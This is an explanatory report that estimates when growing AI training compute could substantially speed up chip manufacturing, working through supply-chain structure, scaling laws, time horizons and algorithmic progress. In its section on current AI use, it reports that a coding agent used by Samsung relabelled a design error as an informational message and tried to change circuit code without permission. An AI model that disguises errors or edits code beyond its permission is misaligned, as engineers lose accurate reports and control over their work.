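# How much training compute AI needs before it can speed up chip manufacturing

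## The question and the background it needs

AI developers have improved their systems partly by training them with ever more computation. The chips they use come from a small group of factories and machine makers whose output grows slowly. The question is how much further training compute would have to grow before AI could substantially speed up chip manufacturing, or help a country build its own chip supply chain. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for chip manufacturing specifically, so an answer has to combine separate estimates of what the AI would need to be able to do, how much training compute that would take, how fast training compute can grow, and how much the AI would then speed up the factories.

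*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but compute depends on chips, which are physical goods. The paper describes the chip supply chain as highly inelastic, meaning that output responds little when demand rises.

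Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The industry association SEMI expects capacity for advanced chips to grow 14% a year from 2025 through 2028, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028*. Developers have covered the difference by taking a larger share of the industry's output, using faster chips and running them for longer, but all of these have limits. If AI could multiply chip output, forecasts that treat the chip supply as a ceiling would be too low because of a feedback called the chip production loop, in which AI helps make more chips and those chips train and run more AI.

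AI's effect on chip manufacturing may turn out to be weak. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that even AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) would raise the industry's growth rate by only 20–30%. That would lift SEMI's 14% a year to 17 or 18%. The estimate comes from someone who has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip factories, but who calls it a guess because much of the information needed to improve it is proprietary.

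Export controls are the other reason to ask. The United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, puts China's expected output of AI chips in 2026 at 1–2% of what US companies produce. To replace the most important of these machines, China would have to repeat a development effort that took the Dutch company ASML 17 years and €6 billion. If AI shortened that effort, the controls would stop working sooner.

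### Training compute and the largest runs

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into training a model. The numbers are so large that people write them in powers of ten: 1e26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. (FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a speed, and describes a chip.)

Training starts from a model whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values. The computer feeds the model pieces of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Further training then improves the model's behaviour and its skill at tasks such as programming and mathematics, and a full count of training compute includes this work. A common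 rule of thumb for the first stage is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8e25 FLOP.

The same total can be calculated from the hardware used. In a study of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI puts the Llama run at 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 72 days. That is about 4e14 FLOP/s per chip, or 40% of the H100's peak speed in the number format Meta used. The rest of the capacity is unused, largely because chips wait for data and for one another.

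Most developers of leading models no longer publish enough information for either calculation, so the estimates below vary in quality. The estimates for OpenAI's GPT models come from an October 2026 New York Times article, which Internazionale published in Italian as *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026).

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
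|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8e19 | Internazionale |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5e21 | Internazionale |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6e24 | Internazionale |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Internazionale |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 4e25 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 1e27 | Internazionale |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run. Its estimate for Grok 4 is significantly uncertain and relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch describes as often vague. The Astra figure is newer and about twice as large. OpenAI has not published a total, but it said Astra's training run was its largest yet and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the H100 is one type of GPU) at a site in Texas, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the speed of the Llama run,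 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 1e27 operations. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed, they would need about half that, and newer chips would cut it further. The estimate is therefore plausible for a run of the size OpenAI describes, but this does not confirm it.

When a developer discloses too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for keeping a list of large models, but they can't be used to find out how capability depends on compute, because they are made by assuming a relationship between the two.

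Training compute in these figures covers only the final run that produces the model, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* makes explicit, and not the experiments that come before. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so anyone starting from scratch would need much more than 1e27 FLOP to arrive at a model like Astra. The size of the largest run also does not show how many chips a company has. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. At Llama's speed per chip, that fleet could perform 1e27 operations in under three weeks if it did nothing else, but about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users.

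### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia, AMD or Google designs the chip, using software that comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. None of these designers makes its own leading-edge chips, so they send the finished layout to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others. For the best AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Samsung and Intel are the nearest alternatives. The layout then goes onto a set of photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. TSMC makes its most advanced masks itself, but the blank plates come from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC.

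The chip is made in a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Machines deposit a film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. IAPS explains that an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine. Only ASML makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. One of these machines can cost nearly $400 million. For coarser layers, fabs use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon supply the more advanced DUV machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron dominate deposition and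 etching, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection.

The chip industry sorts its manufacturing technology into generations called process nodes, which are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. In *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, Liu and Wong report that moving from 7 nm to 4 nm technology let Nvidia fit 80 billion transistors into essentially the same area that had held 54 billion. They argue that every major milestone in AI over three decades depended on the leading node of its time, from 40 nm chips for the image-recognition network that started the current era to 5 nm chips for the first ChatGPT. Both held senior posts at TSMC when they wrote this, so they could be expected to take this view, but the dates of the milestones and the nodes do match.

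A processor is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips and running vertical connections through them. Packaging joins the memory to the processor. It can also join several processors together, which matters because lithography machines cannot print a single chip larger than about 800 square millimetres, and AI processors have already reached that size. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, mounts several chips on a shared piece of silicon, with room for up to six processors of the maximum size and a dozen stacks of memory. Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM limited the supply of AI chips in 2024, so a faster fab would not have helped much that year.

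Manufacturers test chips before and after packaging, mostly on machines from Advantest and Teradyne. These tests measure the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Raising yield is the cheapest way to increase output because it requires no new buildings or machines.

IAPS estimates that a new fab costs $10–20 billion, with equipment making up 70–80% of that. An AI that halved the cost of constructing the building would therefore save 10–15% of the total. Construction takes years. TSMC began work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Lead time is the time between ordering a machine or deciding to build a plant and having it in production. For a new fab, it includes the time other companies need to build the machines.

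### The estimate as a chain

An estimate of when AI could speed all this up has four parts:

1. The required capability: what an AI system must be able to do before it makes a substantial difference to chip production.
2. The compute requirement: the training compute at which AI gains that capability, given the algorithms of a stated year. The year matters because better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute.
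3. The growth of compute: how fast the largest training runs get larger.
4. The speed-up: how much faster the industry expands once such an AI exists.

The compute requirement and the growth of compute combine into a date by simple arithmetic. Call the requirement divided by the largest run so far the compute gap. If the largest run grows by the same factor every year, then after t years it has grown by that factor to the power t, and it closes the gap when the two are equal. Taking logarithms gives

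years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth factor)

If the requirement is 1e30 FLOP, a round number used for illustration, training compute must grow 2,000-fold from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, that takes about 4.7 years. Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the annual growth factor. The table shows how the result changes across that range, with a slower growth factor of 3, and with different starting points.

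| Yearly growth factor | Years from 5e26 (Grok 4) | Years from 1e27 (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Counting from Astra instead of Grok 4 shortens the wait from 4.7 years to 4.3, but it moves the date from spring 2030 to the end of 2030. This is because Astra came out in September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by Astra's release, three times the estimate for Astra. Perhaps a larger run exists that nobody outside the company that ran it knows about, or perhaps growth has slowed. The training compute of OpenAI's flagship models grew nearly 50-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra. That is about threefold a year, and it is the reason for the first row of the table.

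Because the formula takes the logarithm of the compute requirement, errors in the requirement have a limited effect on the date. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold error moves the date by 1.4 years. But nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of ten, and a thousandfold error moves the date by more than four years. The formula also dates only the training run, not the speed-up. If the first extra chips have to come from new fabs, a lead time like that of TSMC's Arizona plant adds more than three years.

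### What continued scaling assumes

People who talk about continued scaling assume both that training compute will keep growing and that more of it will keep producing more capable AI.

The first can fail because developers lack the means or the will. Epoch AI judges that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030, limited first by electric power and then by chip manufacturing. The illustrative 1e30 FLOP is five times that, so expecting it in 2030 goes beyond what Epoch considers likely. Even a feasible run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and developers may choose not to do it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to commercial pressure, because OpenAI had found better returns in the later stages of training and did not want to take the time to scale those up.

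The assumption about capability rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. They have held up well over a very wide range, but they predict the error in guessing the next token, and useful skills improve much less regularly. Internazionale notes that AI's improvement per unit of compute is hard to express because the capabilities in question are so varied and so difficult to measure. Scores in mathematics and programming have risen along with compute. Those gains don't establish that the ability to find out why a fab's yield dropped will rise too, and the companies that own the fabs hold most of the training data for that skill.

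## What counts as speeding up chip manufacturing

"Speeding up chip manufacturing" covers several kinds of work, and AI will probably become useful for them at different levels of training compute. For example, an AI might be very good at designing chips but unable to find out why a fab's yield dropped.

### Five targets

AI could improve chip designs, speed up research into manufacturing processes, raise yield in existing fabs, speed up the production of machines and fabs, or help a country copy a supply chain that others already have.

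Design is the closest of these to what AI already does well. Engineers describe a circuit in code at the register-transfer level (RTL). Software then checks the code, turns it into a layout and estimates the circuit's speed and power use, so an AI can try many versions without anyone making a wafer. A better design gets more computation out of each wafer, but it doesn't increase the number of wafers.

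Process research develops the recipe for a new node: the materials, the shape of the transistors and the settings for each step. Simulations narrow the options, but engineers still have to run real wafers. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer explains that one run can take months, and that leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of repeated runs to get a process working well. An AI that chose experiments well enough to halve the number of runs would save far more time than one that only analysed each run faster.

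Raising yield means finding faults in a process that already runs. According to the same engineer, a change at step 50 can cause defects at step 350, some faults appear only at full production volume, and the sensors sometimes miss the signal. General reasoning ability helps, but the AI also needs the fab's own records, and more training compute is a poor substitute for them.

Building chipmaking machines and fabs is mostly physical work. ASML's suppliers grind optics, and assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. AI can improve the planning, but to speed up the work much more, it would have to direct the workers or robots doing it.

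A country that copies an existing supply chain knows that the technology works, which spares it many dead ends. It still has to replace the suppliers it can't buy from and work out what those suppliers' staff know but never wrote down. This requires some of each skill above, applied to older technology. Success might change who makes chips without raising world output.

If more training compute improves computer-based work first, design should need the least compute, process research more, and robot work the most. Yield and copying are harder to place because they depend so much on who has the data.

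### Three feedback loops

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other software, which produces better AI on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories makes more powerful chips. The third is the chip production loop, and their main example of it is robots that do all the work of building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials.

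They expect companies to automate software first because the work is entirely virtual, and AI developers have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data themselves. Chip technology should take longer because its tasks are more varied, researchers outside the AI companies pass on much of the knowledge in person, and only physical experiments can show whether an idea works. Chip production comes last because it involves a very wide range of mental and physical tasks across the supply chain, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

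The delays follow the same order. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. New chip technology needs many months, since fabs have to adopt it and then build up a stock of new chips. More chip production needs new fabs, which take years. Delays also vary within each loop. A fab can often start making a new chip design immediately, but an improvement to an EUV machine has no effect until ASML builds the machine and a fab installs it. Forethought also expects AI to shorten the longer delays as it improves, for example by finding faster ways to build fabs.

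The argument about order is convincing for full automation, but AI could raise chip output well before full automation. For instance, it could improve yield without robots or construction. So part of the chip production loop could start at about the same time as the chip technology loop, if fab owners gave AI access to their data.

### Faster tasks and faster growth

Making one task faster often does little for the whole project. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, sets out the arithmetic for chip design. Suppose a task takes up a fraction f of a project's time and AI does it s times faster. If the steps follow one another and everything else stays the same, then

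overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If a task takes 20% of a project's time (f = 0.2) and becomes 20 times faster (s = 20), the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster. Even if the task took no time, the speed-up would be 1.25. Wang, an independent researcher, chose the 20% as an illustration and has not measured it, but any project whose other steps stay slow is limited in the same way.

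The formula describes how long one project takes. A fab's output depends more on its slowest group of machines, because every wafer has to pass through them. If those machines process 5% more wafers, the fab may produce 5% more. The same improvement anywhere else may only lengthen the queue in front of them.

A rise in output is also different from a rise in the growth rate. If a fab raises its yield from 70% to 90%, it gets 29% more working chips from the same wafers, about as much as two years of growth at SEMI's 14% a year. But the fab can't repeat that gain, since going from 90% to 100% would add only another 11%.

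In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) draw the same distinction for physical production in general. They suggest that AI could first direct human workers, watching through phone cameras and advising each person in real time. This would produce a one-time increase in output, which they guess might be tenfold, ending when people were working about as efficiently as they can. Robots that build more robots would keep output growing, because the more robots there are, the faster they can build others.

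### A threshold for "substantial"

In this report, AI substantially speeds up chip manufacturing if it doubles the yearly growth in advanced wafer output for at least three years, compared with what the industry would have achieved without AI's help. There is no agreed threshold, and others would be reasonable. "Advanced" means 7 nm and below, as in SEMI's forecasts. Output is measured in wafers adjusted for yield, so raising the share of working chips counts as increasing output.

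With SEMI's figure of 14% annual growth as the baseline, the threshold is 28%. Output would then double every 2.8 years instead of every 5.3, and after three years it would be 42% higher than without AI. Better yield alone could hardly achieve this, because a fab that starts at 70% yield would have to reach 99%.

The three-year requirement matters because growth is uneven anyway. SEMI forecasts that advanced capacity will rise from 982,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028. That is 18% growth in 2026 and about 10% a year afterwards, so a single good year would be weak evidence of a speedup. Even 28% is far below the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so an industry that passed the threshold would loosen the limit on chip supply but not remove it.

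The comparison with an industry that gets no help from AI is the hardest part to measure, because AI also raises chip output by creating demand. In its October 2026 outlook, SEMI expects spending on equipment for 300 mm wafers, the standard size in modern fabs, to rise 31% this year to $149 billion, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). From the same outlook, 박 (2026), in *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러*, reports that 13 new fabs or production lines will start up or produce their first wafers in 2026, and 23 in 2027. If growth in wafer output picks up in 2028, this spending may fully explain it. The 14% forecast also dates from June 2025, and if it is now too low, the threshold should be higher too.

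Counting advanced wafers leaves out memory, which AI processors need. SEMI (2026) expects spending on equipment for memory fabs to grow 29% in 2026, but memory capacity to rise only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. The higher spending adds little capacity partly because newer kinds of memory are more complex to make. Memory could therefore limit the supply of AI chips even if processor output passed the threshold.

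For a country building its own supply chain, the useful measure is how many years AI saves in reaching a given volume of chips at a given node, not growth in world output.

### What AI already does in chipmaking

Chipmakers use AI in design, mask-making, inspection and scheduling. Most published figures come from companies that sell the tools, and each figure usually covers one task.

The largest numbers are for computational lithography. Light bends around the fine features of a mask and blurs the printed pattern, so software calculates how to distort the mask to compensate. eeNews Europe's *TSMC, Synopsys using Nvidia's AI-capable cuLitho for production* reported in 2024 that a set of masks for one chip can take 30 million hours or more of processor time, and that TSMC was moving this work to Nvidia's cuLitho software. The companies claimed a 45-fold speed-up for masks with curved shapes.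 NVIDIA (2026) now claims a much smaller improvement for TSMC, of 20–50% in cost-effectiveness or cycle time over ordinary processors at the same cost of ownership. The two figures measure different things, but the second is more relevant to a fab with a fixed budget. Much of the gain in both cases comes from running the calculations on GPUs, so it is weak evidence about what a more capable AI model would add.

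Nvidia also reports that TSMC runs chemistry simulations 50 times faster on average, which could help process research. It claims improvements in process control, scheduling and defect classification but gives no numbers. TSMC is still only exploring Nvidia's software for a virtual fab where it could test equipment layouts.

Design agents, AI systems that write code and run design tools on their own, depend much more directly on the capability of the underlying model. TechSpot's *Samsung says Claude Code can cut chip design work* reports that System LSI, Samsung's chip design division, used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to finish a project in about two days that would normally have taken more than a month. The agent also made serious mistakes, such as relabelling an error as an informational message and trying to change circuit code without permission. These are Samsung's own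 examples, and they don't show how much time its engineers spent checking the results.

Cadence and Synopsys, which sell design software, report gains of up to 10 and 50 times on selected tasks. Wang notes that neither figure measures the time to deliver a whole chip. He also cites a 2024 vendor-sponsored survey in which only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip on the first attempt and 75% ran late. A failed first attempt can mean manufacturing the chip again, so an AI that caught more errors might save more time than one that wrote code faster.

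In *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI*, the consultancy McKinsey estimates that AI typically raises equipment throughput in fabs by 3–5%. It could also shorten reviews of process changes, which usually take 9 to 12 months, by up to 20%. In one North American fab project, AI scheduling cut construction time by two months, or 10%. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so these numbers are more likely to be too high than too low. If the throughput gain applied to the slowest machines in every advanced fab, it would be a one-time gain equal to about three to four and a half months of growth at 14% a year.

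### Three test cases

Suppose first that new software cuts mask computation tenfold. A new design would reach the fab sooner, but the lithography machines would print no faster. Wafer processing, which takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips according to 2021 industry figures cited by Wang, would also take just as long. The software would fall far short of the threshold. Faster computation might let fabs use better mask patterns and so raise yield, but that is another one-off gain.

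An AI that replaced every office-based engineer would do far more. It could take over chip design, choose experiments for process research and look for the causes of defects around the clock. This is close to the case that *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* examines, with AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed. The growth rate it arrives at, 17 or 18%, is well short of 28% because wafer runs, machine-building and construction still take time. The Samsung engineer names a result that would change his mind: ASML going from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. (Elsewhere in the post he gives the 65 as a quarterly figure.)

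The estimate may be too low, since AI engineers could redesign the machines to be easier to build, and AI could direct human workers as Davidson and Hadshar describe. A one-off doubling of output, spread over six years, would raise annual growth from 14% to 28% for those years. Better chip designs could also greatly increase the total computing power of new chips while the number of wafers hardly changed. The threshold wouldn't count this gain, even though AI developers would care about it just as much.

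The third case adds robots under the AI's direction. The sources disagree sharply about how much robots would help, but they are considering different jobs for them. The Samsung engineer expects little from humanoid robots because leading-edge fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repair, and replacing the technicians who do that work would add little. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Robots that build fabs, machines and more robots could pass the threshold easily, but only if they could also do the work of the most specialised suppliers, such as the makers of EUV optics. Otherwise, a shortage of lithography machines could limit chip production even while the rest of the economy doubled. Samsung has said it is developing AI models for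 factory machines and humanoid robots (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but it plans for these robots to work alongside people in its factories, which is far short of having robots build the factories.

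## From training compute to capability

Training compute matters for chipmaking only if more of it produces AI that can do more of the work. Scaling laws show only that a model's error falls as compute grows, so forecasters add a second step, based on much less data, that links compute to test results.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to split a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

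L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. Together, these two terms are the reducible error, which more compute can shrink. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

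Training compute C is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best split is the one where shifting a little compute either way gains nothing, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If developers keep to that split as compute grows, both terms shrink at the same rate:

reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the original constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 30% (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70), and a thousand times the compute cuts it by 65%.

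To test their result, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the formula's published constants fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β worsened the fit. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It implies that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70.

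The new exponent is 0.178, so halving the reducible error takes about 49 times the compute, rather than the roughly 90 times implied by the original fit. The table applies both fits to the best split at each budget, starting from Chinchilla's 5.9e23 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error, original fit | Total error, original fit | Reducible error, new fit | Total error, new fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
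| 5.9e23 | 0.240 | 1.93 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| 5.9e24 | 0.169 | 1.86 | 0.104 | 1.92 |
| 5.9e26 | 0.083 | 1.77 | 0.046 | 1.86 |

A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the total error by only 6–8%, because most of the error is irreducible.

The law has held up fairly well since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that Chinchilla's main results hold even if the models' parameter counts are off by up to 15%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calls the fit "relatively poor" next to more flexible statistical methods, but its own refit gives the same exponent of 0.178. The revised law in *Skaling* (2026) fits one large set of training runs slightly better than Chinchilla's formula does, but the two are about equally accurate on the runs furthest from the fitted data. Accuracy at long extrapolation matters most here, because GPT-6 Astra used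 about 1,700 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

Developers also deliberately depart from the best split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a given budget. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so companies accept a less efficient training run. Llama 3.1 405B used about 39 tokens per parameter.

### From error to tasks

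Loss is an average over all tokens, but a single wrong token can make a task fail. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of how loss relates to task success. If the reducible error is L per token, the chance of getting a token right is about e^(−L). If a task requires T correct tokens in a row, and errors are independent, the chance of success is e^(−LT).

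Suppose the loss L is 0.10. The model then completes a 10-token task 37% of the time and a 100-token task almost never. Ten times the compute lowers L to 0.07, which raises success on the short task to 50% but leaves it below 0.1% on the long one. The same improvement in loss can look like steady progress on one task and no progress on another. Real tasks allow more errors than this calculation assumes, because many tokens don't matter and an AI can notice and fix its own mistakes. Nobody knows how to predict from the loss alone when an AI will be able to do a task such as planning a process experiment.

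So researchers measure capability directly and plot it against compute, sometimes by combining many benchmarks into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 179 models a capability score and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty score, using the values that best reproduce 1,324 published results. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within a family of models trained the same way, the score rises by about 0.39 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much compute.

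The other common measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares horizons with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the horizon grows roughly as compute to the power 0.45.

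Two other methods give different exponents, one much lower and one higher. If a task is a chain of independent steps, the time horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so Chinchilla's original exponent of 0.154 applies directly. Ho and colleagues also found a relationship between their index and the time horizon, and multiplying the slope of that relationship by the slope of the index against compute gives 0.62. The table shows how much the results differ between these exponents if algorithms stay fixed.

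| Route from compute to time horizon | Exponent | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla error and independent steps | 0.154 | 1.4 times the horizon | 2.9 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues' direct fit | 0.454 | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Ho and colleagues' index, converted to horizons | 0.62 | 4.2 times | 72 times |

The first row is probably too low because it leaves out error correction and everything developers do after the first stage of training. The other two are closer to real tasks, but they aren't independent of each other because both rely on the Llama 3.1 family. If the index route uses only that family's slope, its exponent drops to 0.44.

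Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does. Their plots also level off slightly for the largest models. They suspect this is partly because Meta trained Llama 3.1 models of every size on the same text. Correcting for that improves the fit, but some of the leveling off remains. If it is real, each further tenfold increase in compute improves capability less than the last.

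Both measures also have limits. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that a single score hides specialisation. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their index predicts and worse on an image-based one. Time horizons are based on software tasks, and METR's public data contains 228 of them, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calls the method useful for description but notes that it lacks an underlying model of how an AI solves a problem. A good fit to past models therefore gives little assurance that the method will hold for much longer tasks.

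### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a training run of 1e27 FLOP at the end of the year is equivalent to one of 3e27 FLOP at the start.

Chinchilla is an example. The earlier recipe favoured large models trained on little text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that switching to Chinchilla's recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM.

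Estimates of the total yearly gain differ enormously. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | First stage of training | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training, measured by time horizon | 3.5 times (95% interval about 2 to 37) |
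| Ho and colleagues | All training, measured by the index, for the most capable models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | The same, for the models with the best algorithms | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| A 2026 estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' list | All training | 10 times |

Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating how much compute alone improves a model, because researchers credit algorithms with the rest. If they overestimate the effect of compute, they underestimate algorithmic progress. In Ho and colleagues' data, the Llama 2 family gives an algorithmic gain of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 20 times. The researchers trust the second figure less but have no firm reason to exclude it.

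These differences compound over five years. The table shows how much physical compute in 2031 would achieve the same result as the earlier illustrative requirement of 1e30 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. The last column shows how long it would take to close a 1,000-fold gap, roughly the one between GPT-6 Astra and 1e30 FLOP, if physical compute also grew fivefold a year.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Gain over five years | Physical compute needed in 2031 (FLOP) | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
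|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1e30 | 4.3 |
| 3 times | 243 | 4e27 | 2.6 |
| 6 times | 7,776 | 1.3e26 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 1e25 | 1.8 |
| 50 times | 310 million | 3e21 | 1.3 |

If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, the job would take a training run about four times the size of Astra's. At a factor of 10, it would take half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, and at 50, less than OpenAI used for GPT-2. The last figure is not believable. High rates may describe a short burst of progress or hold only for large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. If so, a developer with little compute can't get the full gain, and the lower rows of the table understate the compute it would need.

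The estimated dates vary much less than the estimates of physical compute. Raising the assumed efficiency gain from 3 to 50 times a year changes the compute needed in 2031 by a factor of more than a million, but changes the wait by little more than a year. A forecast of when AI could help with chipmaking can therefore be moderately informative even if the FLOP figure behind it is almost useless.

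### Calendar time or effective compute

METR's best-known chart plots time horizons against release dates, and the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues argue that this trend depends on compute. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on how much compute developers spend on experiments. Both kinds of compute grew steadily over the period, so the horizon did too. It follows that if compute growth halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. (If they count researchers as an input too, it falls by 45% instead of 50%.)

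In OpenAI's projections of its own spending, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model's forecast for AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays would be longer if returns to compute are levelling off.

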